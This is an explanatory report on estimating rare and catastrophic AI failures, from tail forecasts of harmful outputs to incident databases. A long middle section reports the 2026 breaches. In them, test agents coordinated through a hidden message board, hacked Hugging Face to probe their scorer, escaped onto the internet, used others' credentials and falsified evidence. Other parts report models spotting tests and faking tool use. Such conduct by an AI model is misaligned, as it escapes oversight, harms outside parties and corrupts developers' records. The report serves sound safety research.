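The choice of the Gumbel form is also open to question. Jones and colleagues support it by analogy with the regular fall in a model's prediction error during training, and leave tests of the other extreme value families to later work. Their line implies that p approaches 1 as n grows, however small p is in the test, and the data may not justify this. In the example, p reaches 0.45 for the top query in a billion. The method can forecast that a failure is a long way off, but it cannot detect a ceiling below 1 on a behaviour's probability.

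### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues fitted the line to a small set of queries and compared the forecast with the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all the set sizes they tried, on two Claude models and their versions without safety training.

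The average error in those trials was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, which makes these errors less serious than they sound. Forecasting one in a trillion when the true probability is one in a billion is a thousandfold error with little practical effect. The average absolute error was below 0.02.

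An underestimate is the more dangerous mistake, because a developer could conclude from it that a model is safe to release. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time. An unbiased method would do so half the time, so this one errs on the side of caution. A normal curve fitted to all the scores, instead of only the top ten, underestimated the worst query 72% of the time. In a related experiment, the overestimates grew as the forecasts extended further.

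Even when the worst query is unlikely to fail, small chances of failure build up over many queries, as they do over the lifetime of a dike. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined chance from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Most of these results concern one fixed sentence per hazard, but a model could reveal the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Many, but not all, of the tails were still roughly straight. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would succeed on more than half of its attempts. Jones and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions on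 whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. Forecasts of the worst case were off by 0.05 on average, but the researchers warn that a model's choice between two written options might not match what it does in open-ended use.

A larger gap is that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, so the experiments cover a change in the number of queries but not the kind of query. Real users find new uses for a model, and people who want dangerous answers change their approach when one fails. The largest forecast also covered only about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries but have not checked it at that scale.

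### Asking the same question 10,000 times

To estimate the chance of any harmful answer, however it is worded, researchers have to sample answers and judge them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with 313 harmful queries and five fairly small models trained to refuse such queries. They first took one answer per query, with the model always picking the most likely token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per query and used another model to judge whether each was harmful.

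| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one attempt | Queries with a harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this rise could come from the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries even if the model never gave a harmful one. But if false alarms are equally common for every model, the result for Olmo-3-7B means they can account for at most 18% of queries, far short of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

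Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They altered the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled answers from the altered version, and corrected for the change. If p(x) is the probability that the real model gives answer x to a query, and q(x) is the probability that the altered one does, the estimate from k answers is

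(1/k)·Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)]·h(x_i)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose only one harmful answer exists, and the real model gives it with probability 0.0001 and the altered model with probability 0.2. About 100 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful. Each gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, which is 0.0001. With 500 answers from the real model, the chance of seeing the harmful answer would be only 5%.

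Real harmful answers come in many wordings with different weights, which makes the estimate noisier. Angell and colleagues still matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The formula is right on average only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the real one can. If the altered model almost never gives some type of harmful answer that the real one gives, a few hundred samples will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. Some estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, but plain sampling could confirm them only down to about 1 in 10,000.

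Angell and colleagues also had a model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. Rewording a query often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. A developer who measures the risk for one wording very precisely therefore still knows little about the risk when another user words the same request differently.

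Measuring many wordings works better. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst case in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the queries at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both groups, and the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first. The result is stronger evidence for the single-query estimates than for predictions about much larger sets of queries.

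### A probability that depends on the prompts

Each of these probabilities applies only to a particular mix of queries. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define such a mix exactly in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their program, RareTrap, uses a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into 40-token prompts. It then estimates how often a prompt makes the tested model write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat itself almost endlessly, failures that waste a lot of computing.

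RareTrap estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. It tries 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest answers. It then makes small changes to those prompts to get a new set of 1,000 whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest of the 100, and repeats until enough answers pass 20,000 tokens. Each repeat multiplies the probability by one-tenth, much as an event tree multiplies the chances along a path. For Qwen3-14B, the shortest answers kept in the first two steps were 440 and 645 tokens long, and about a third of the next set passed 20,000. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or 0.33%, and used 2,800 prompts.

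With one common set of prompts, the estimates for ten openly available models ranged from 0.13% to 100%. The choice of prompts mattered almost as much. For one Nvidia model, the estimated chance of an over-long answer was 55% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues say that their results are not estimates of how often a failure will occur in use. A developer can use them to compare models under the same conditions, but the ranking could differ with the queries that people send. The estimates agreed well with plain sampling in four comparisons, but none of these tested probabilities much smaller than plain sampling can measure.

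### Estimates without a bad example

These methods all work from particular queries and the model's answers to them. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe even when nobody can find a query that causes one. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant and a detector that recognizes any design that would cause large-scale harm. If such designs are rare enough, even billions of samples may not contain one, but researchers might still be able to estimate the chance from the model's internal calculations.

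Suppose the detector responds only when 20 internal quantities are all unusually large, and each is large for one input in 100. If the quantities are independent, as the two reactor pumps were wrongly assumed to be, the chance that all 20 are large is 10^−40, far too small to measure by sampling. If a common cause makes all 20 large once in a million inputs, the chance is at least one in a million.

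The Alignment Research Center recognizes this problem and illustrates it with its own simplest method, which follows probabilities through the model one layer at a time. In the example, one layer computes a yes-or-no value that is hard to predict, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two agree. They always agree, but a method that doesn't record where the values came from treats them as independent coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

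The case for continuing anyway is that a rough estimate might be enough. A system with harmful aims might behave well whenever it detected a test, and sampling would then find nothing. But it would probably still mistake a test for real use occasionally. Catastrophic plans are too complicated for a harmless system to produce by accident, so even a small chance of such a mistake would distinguish the harmful system, and researchers would only need an estimate good enough to detect that difference.

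That argument depends on a detector the Center does not know how to build and on estimates that, in its experiments, had not beaten importance sampling. The Center also concedes that a system could wait for a particular event that testers cannot foresee or imitate. The proposal identifies a real limit of sampling, but it is still a research plan and not yet a method developers could use.

### Replaying real conversations

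None of this research compared its forecasts with what a model did after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that makes this comparison. Researchers take a conversation a user had with the current model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as inventing facts or helping with violent crime. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, researchers run the same check on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

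The fuller account, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four models in the GPT-5 series. The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

Williams and colleagues also compared the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the existing tests in seven (54%). The two methods differed in five cases, three of which were about extremist content. The existing tests had produced no extremist answers from any of the models,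 so they predicted no change. This is a weakness of the existing tests, but 13 cases is a small sample.

The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the claim that the simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for four of the behaviours with the largest changes or forecast errors.

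| Behaviour | Rate for previous model | Simulation forecast | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI argues that behaviours whose rates change a lot matter most, and for these the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. This is a reasonable defence, since a developer mainly wants warning of an increase. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so a developer cannot use the simulation only for those.

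The timing also weakens the test a little, because the final forecasts came after the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before OpenAI released it in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April. Nobody on the team had looked at the results by then, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit. They later corrected two errors in the comparison, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

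### Changed queries and imperfect replays

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automatic search through simulated replies would have found it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 in 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate had not changed from the previous model would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

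To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release. The error then splits into two parts:

forecast/actual = (forecast/rerun) × (rerun/actual)

The first ratio measures the effect of a change in what people ask, because the forecast and the rerun use the same model and simulation but conversations from different periods. The second ratio measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces real use, because the rerun and the actual rate involve the same model and period. The two errors can partly cancel.

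The shift in queries alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 for any behaviour, so for calculator hacking the simulation must have been wrong by a factor of eight or more. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. OpenAI regards it as good news that the larger error came from the simulation, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do.

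That is right for these four models, which followed each other within months and had similar uses. But if a new model can do something earlier ones could not, people will ask it for things that do not appear in any old conversation, and the error from changed queries could be much larger. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such a jump in capability.

OpenAI also could not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate would still occur nearly 5,000 times a day. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is even less sensitive. With 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new kinds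 that would occur at least once in about 35,000 replies, assuming that their search finds anything that appears ten times.

Williams and colleagues suggest estimating rates below the floor by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. This would help with rare failures in ordinary conversations, but not with failures that would appear only in new uses.

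Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the work with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts correctly identified which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. An auditor could learn something from forecasts based on public chats, but they are a much weaker check than OpenAI can run with its own conversations.

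### Models that recognize a test

Another advantage of real conversations over invented ones is that a model is less likely to take them for tests. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the tests measure different behaviour from what occurs in real use, and more tests of the same kind will not correct the estimate. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test records as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave that label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

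Williams and colleagues also checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was probably being tested in 1.2 to 26.8% of cases in conventional tests for deception or cheating, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was close to the rate in real ones. This check works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, and they expect that later models may reason less openly.

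Conversations are easier to replay than the work of AI agents, which use tools to edit files, run programs and send requests over a network. A single task can involve hundreds of actions, and letting an unreleased model use the real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed pairs of real and imitated sessions to another model, which at first mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code, records of past tool responses and a read-only network connection, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

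A convincing imitation can still give an inaccurate forecast. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones, but that check didn't include a new model or a new kind of work.

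## The AI agent breaches of 2026 and what incident records show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI already had a two-month record of smaller misbehaviour by similar agents, so the attack is a good case for checking how much such a record helps forecasters predict a much larger event.

### The attack on Hugging Face

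In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with fewer safeguards than released models have, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

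OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. The fullest account of how some of them came to work together is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work and passed assignments to each other. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single organizer.

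The agents were trying to pass their tests, and within hours of the board's first message they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag as well. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on an attempt to steal solutions. METR's explanation fits the timing better, because many agents had held the correct flag for days, as OpenAI notes. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how the flag was obtained, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

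METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They had to use AI tools, which they call often unreliable, to read most of them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Some agents had tampered with the evidence, a problem that flood researchers don't face. About 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries that the agents had made.

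### The warnings before July

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists the earlier events. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and more notes soon followed. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet from runs that were supposed to have no internet access, and agents in other runs had used other people's Hugging Face credentials. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time.

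On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff decided the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's repairs happened to wipe the board, but the leaders in charge of the response did not realize what it had been for. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a new board appeared the next day.

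By the end of May, agents had already sent each other unauthorized messages, escaped onto the internet and used outsiders' credentials. A forecaster could have expected all three to happen again. But the record contained nothing like 700 agents attacking one company. If OpenAI had run 50 large tests without a mass attack, the chance of one happening in the next test could still have been as high as 6%, by the rule of three.

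The size of the attack depended on feedback between the agents, because each one that joined the board made the board more useful to the next. Feedback was also the problem with the crowded funds of 2007. Even a long record of what agents do alone does not measure how strongly they will influence each other.

OpenAI calls the attack an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents. But these conditions were not independent. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, so every full run of the test included tasks that might be impossible. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93% were from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that were stuck kept trying, looked for help and found each other. If each condition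 were present in one test in ten, all three would coincide once in 1,000 tests if they were independent, but could coincide nearly once in ten if one tends to bring about the other two.

The process was also changing. OpenAI later searched its training records and found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common as training went on, as had unauthorized messages between agents. Plotting those rates in June would have given OpenAI a strong reason to stop the tests, although a search then would have found less, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the attack. But the alert of 27 June did not depend on hindsight. Like TEPCO's managers in 2008, OpenAI's staff did not need an accurate probability to justify a small precaution, such as pausing one test.

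### Breaches at Anthropic and in a British test

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that these models, too, were being tested without their usual cyber safeguards. A misconfigured outside test environment had given them internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during an AISI test. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose.

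These breaches did not become public in the order they happened. Anthropic's earliest breach took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The cluster of reports in July and August therefore reflects when companies looked more than when agents began to misbehave.

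The letter also quotes Anthropic's explanation of one breach. Mythos 5 recognized that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated. The model did harm because it mistook the real world for a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will recognize a test and behave better during it.

### What the risk reports had said

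Anthropic had published several ratings of the risk that its models' own actions, against their developer's wishes, would contribute to a later catastrophe.

| Date | Anthropic document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Risk update | Very low, but higher than before |
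| 24 July 2026 | System card for Claude Opus 5 | Very low for Claude Fable 5, with no new concerns about Opus 5 |
| 14 August 2026 | Risk Report | Low |

The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The second comes from an Anthropic report that left out harm people cause deliberately. Anthropic published the 24 July rating in its *System Card* (2026), the day after it started looking for breaches and six days before it disclosed them.

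Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. They include sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training data of later models, escaping to operate on its own, and distorting decisions inside governments. None of the eight describes an agent breaking into an unrelated company to finish a test, although the report also has a section on other pathways.

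The April update came closer. In it, Anthropic said it had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, which is a fairly good description of the breaches that began that same month. It judged that this tendency did not significantly raise the risk of seriously harmful actions.

Anthropic had therefore considered this behaviour possible, but mistakenly expected it to do little harm. OpenAI was surprised partly by something it had not considered. It later said that it had designed its test environment to prevent unauthorized internet traffic, a danger it had listed, but had not expected separate test runs to work together.

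The August report raised the rating to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that hacking accounted for most of the changes, even though it was not one of the report's four threat models.

In the same report, Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict that it had given itself in February. The downgrade followed eleven months of contractor chats without a safeguard that Anthropic believed was in place, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. An event tree would have had the same weakness, because a branch for "the filter fails" is useful only if somebody checks that the filter is on. METR's outside review, *Updated Review of "Risks from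 automated R&D" section*, had already found that the February report did not adequately support a different rating, the "very low" risk from AI that automates research.

Anthropic could fairly reply that its main rating concerned catastrophes, and none of the breaches was one. But a rating in words makes it hard to tell how much the breaches should have changed it. Suppose an assessor in March gave a 1 in 100 chance that an agent would break into a real company that year, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a breach would lead to a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe from such a breach that year would then be 1 in a million. Once a breach had happened, it would be at least 1 in 10,000. Most people would call both chances very low, so the label could stay the same while the risk rose a hundredfold.

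There is almost no data on the second factor in that calculation, the chance that a breach leads to a catastrophe. None of the five breaches (the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's three incidents and AISI's one) led to a catastrophe. Even if they were independent, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of such breaches do.

### Rates from repeated tests

Breaches themselves are easier to measure, because a tester can run the same task many times. AISI found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, a rate of 8.2% (95% interval about 4 to 15%). At that rate, a developer who made 36 such runs and read the results would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsanctioned action. Under these conditions the behaviour was common enough to find by repeated testing, without extreme value theory.

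However, the risk depends heavily on the conditions in which a model runs. The model in AISI's reported incident had live internet access and no cyber safeguards. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often its models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses.

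A safeguard that cuts the rate of rule-breaking a hundredfold, from 8% to 0.08%, may still leave too many agents that break the rules. A batch of 20,000 would contain 16 of them on average, and in July a single agent was enough to start the message board.

The interval from 4 to 15% also assumes that runs are independent. That is reasonable for agents that cannot communicate, but not for the attack on Hugging Face, where most of the 700 agents involved joined an attack that others had started. The 700 were 58% of the 1,200 agents on the board, or 3.5% of all the agents launched if OpenAI launched 20,000. Neither percentage is the chance that an agent working alone would attack a company. For a forecast of how often such attacks begin, July 2026 counts as one event, just as the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one because a single wave caused them.

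A rate measured on one model can also be badly wrong for the next. In September AISI reported on a simulated test in which agents could attack targets outside their assignment by tampering with software the targets relied on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. An early version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a developer had measured Sol's rate in 1,000 runs, the confidence interval would have been about 5 to 8%. A forecast that Astra's rate would fall in that range would have been too low by a factor of more than three, and more runs on Sol would not have corrected it.

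### What incident databases record

Researchers have no repeated tests for most kinds of harm, so they use public collections of AI incidents. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. People review the entries in the first two, while the OECD's monitor gathers news reports automatically.

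The number of incidents depends on which sources are counted and how an incident is defined. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined all three sources and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, 6,129 of them from the OECD's monitor. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, had left that monitor out because it was automatic and used a broader definition of an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues kept only entries in which they judged that an AI system had contributed to actual harm. The unfiltered monitor includes some odd entries, such as the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), which records the publication of a risk report.

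Even with a fixed definition, a count mixes three quantities:

reported incidents = harm per unit of use × amount of use × share of harms reported

If use of a system triples and journalists become twice as likely to report its failures, the count of reported incidents rises sixfold even though the system is as safe as before. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the effects of use, reporting and safety. Self-driving cars were the best case, because companies that test them in California must report every collision and the miles they drive. Researchers can therefore compare press coverage with a fairly complete record.

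The AI Incident Database contained only 75 incidents involving self-driving cars over 128 months, with none in 57% of those months. Reports arrived an average of 170 days after the event, so the latest half-year always looks safer than it was. Abraham and colleagues corrected for reporting delay, amount of use and media attention, but found that no such model could determine the risk from the database alone. Nobody counts how much deepfake software is used, so Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the number of people who had bookmarked the main programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, though those people may never have made a deepfake.

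They recommend that expert panels use the data to place each type of harm in one of six phases, such as "rare" or "rapid expansion", as health agencies do with epidemics. The phases are a sensible way to decide when to require reporting or audits, but they don't give planners a probability or any information about the worst case.

Companies could fill some of the gaps, but they seldom do. Allmendinger and colleagues found that organizations that provide or deploy AI systems had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Breaches during internal tests are especially easy to miss because outsiders can see only the damage. For example, Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

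The same researchers checked whether companies had foreseen the harms by comparing 1,901 incidents involving companies listed in the United States with the risks those companies had described to investors. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. That share fell to 42% when the researchers sorted the risks into seven broad categories instead of 24 types. In 26% of the incidents, the company had disclosed no AI harm of any kind.

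Companies may have foreseen the harms they left out of their filings. The law asks them to disclose risks that matter to investors, and a harm to the public may never cost the company anything. The pattern of omissions fits this explanation. Filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but only 2% of those that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Even so, the filings would give a planner a very incomplete list of possible disasters.

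### Severity and news coverage

A tail estimate needs the size of incidents as well as their number, but incident databases rarely record size. They usually grade severity on an ordinal scale, such as minor, moderate and severe, which ranks incidents without measuring how much worse one is than another.

Suppose a database holds 90 minor incidents, nine moderate ones and one severe one. If the three grades are scored as 1, 2 and 3, the severe incident accounts for under 3% of the total harm. If each grade is instead a hundred times as harmful as the one below it, the severe incident accounts for 91%. The recorded grades are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the tail is heavy. The top grade also has no upper limit, so an incident that kills one person can get the same grade as one that kills a million.

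Some grades describe assumed rather than observed harm. When Li and colleagues could not tell whether one of their 499 incidents had caused harm, they coded the worst plausible outcome. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded someone to have a dog put down, and they assumed that the advice was wrong. This was reasonable for their purpose of mapping the types of harm, but it would distort an estimate of how severe incidents are.

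Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, looked for a measure that works within these limits. They used 1,498 incidents from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology tracker that grades each incident on ten kinds of harm and separates direct, indirect and inferred harm. To measure all three together, they extended the Gini index, the usual measure of income inequality. They found that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated.

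Harm can be highly concentrated without having a heavy tail. If 95 of 100 incidents do no environmental harm and the other five do equal amounts, the ordinary Gini index is 0.95, even though none of the five is worse than another. Giudici and colleagues claim only that concentrated categories may deserve a closer look, which is about as much as the grades can support.

Every database has the number of news reports per incident, but this is only a rough substitute for an incident's size. Incidents in the AI Incident Database had an average of a little over four reports each in October 2025. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, built a larger collection from hundreds of millions of news articles. In the older databases they used to train their program, most incidents had few reports, and even the large ones rarely had more than 40 to 50.

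Suppose coverage does grow with harm, but more slowly, so that the number of reports R is proportional to H^γ, where H is the harm. If harm has a tail exponent of α, then

P(R > r) ∝ r^(−α/γ)

With γ at 0.5, an incident needs 100 times the harm to get ten times the coverage. A tail exponent of 0.8 for harm, which implies an infinite mean, would then appear as 1.6 for coverage, and the mean would look finite. Anyone who estimated the tail of harm from the number of reports would badly underestimate how harmful the worst incidents can be.

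Coverage can also overstate how heavy the tail of losses is. Journalists write about famous companies and strange events, so coverage could have a heavy tail even if every incident did the same damage. The attack on Hugging Face was news around the world, though OpenAI says it affected none of its customers' data. Li and colleagues point out that harms which build up slowly, such as a decline in critical thinking, may never enter a database because there is no single event to report. Nobody can estimate γ, or infer the tail of losses from the tail of coverage, without an independent measure of loss for at least some incidents.

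### Estimating the chance of something new

One question about surprise needs neither sizes nor a theory of tails. It is how often the next incident will be of a kind that has not appeared before. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a record has N incidents, and n₁ of them are the only ones of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate is

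P(next incident is of a new kind) ≈ n₁/N

If five of 20 incidents are each the only one of its kind, the chance that the next will be of a new kind is about 25%. The estimate comes from treating the next incident like one removed at random from the 20, which has a five in 20 chance of being unlike any of the other 19.

Good and Turing's estimate gives a probability to events that nobody has thought of. It needs only a count, whereas Tindemans and Strbac's method requires an analyst to define the range of possible outcomes first. The estimate is rough in small samples. If three other kinds had each appeared twice in the 20 incidents, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points. The estimate can also be implausibly low. If the five breaches of 2026 all count as one kind, agents acting on real systems during hacking tests, then n₁ is zero and so is the estimated chance of a new kind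 of breach.

The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type depends heavily on how types are defined. Allmendinger and colleagues classified their 1,901 incidents using 24 types, 22 of which occurred. At most 21 of those could have occurred only once, so the estimated chance of a new type is at most about 1%. But the types are so broad that the attack on Hugging Face would probably fit into an existing one. If types are as narrow as "agents from separate tests organize to attack a company", many other incidents also become types of their own, and the estimate approaches 100%. A useful classification would separate incidents that call for different safeguards.

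Good–Turing also assumes that incidents are independent. Suppose one of the five single incidents was an attack by 700 agents, and the database logged each agent separately. The record would then have 719 incidents but only four single incidents. The estimated chance that the next incident is of a new kind would fall from 25% to 0.6% merely because the database counted one attack 700 times.

Finally, the method assumes that the next incident comes from the same process as the earlier ones. Suppose all 20 incidents involved chatbots, and 25% is a fair estimate of the chance that the next chatbot incident will be of a new kind. If half of next year's incidents involve agents, and 80% of those are of a new kind, the real chance is about 53%. The method would do even worse for Taleb's turkey, because in a record of 1,000 identical days no kind of day occurs only once, so the estimate is zero.

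AI developers' changes can make incidents less likely or more likely. OpenAI shut down the research model behind the July attack, stopped using ExploitGym and tightened its test environment, so the same attack should be less likely. But each new model can do things that earlier ones could not, which gives agents more ways to go wrong. A fall in the share of incidents that are of a new kind would be some evidence that developers' safeguards are catching up, provided the categories had stayed the same.

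## Estimating AI catastrophes that have never happened

No AI incident, including the breaches of 2026, has killed people on the scale of a pandemic or a major war, so forecasters have no past cases to fit a tail to. Their remaining options are to reason from the absence of such events so far, borrow a rate from another kind of event, ask experts, or estimate the probability of each step that would lead to a catastrophe.

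### What a clean record supports

Software engineers have for decades had to judge flight controls and reactor shutdown systems that have never failed. The rule of three gives them an upper limit on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* how long such a system is likely to keep working.

Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, and every rate seems equally plausible before testing. After t0 hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t0·e^(−λ·t0). The chance of another t hours without a failure at rate λ is e^(−λt), and averaging this over λ gives

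P(no failure in the next t hours) = t0/(t0 + t)

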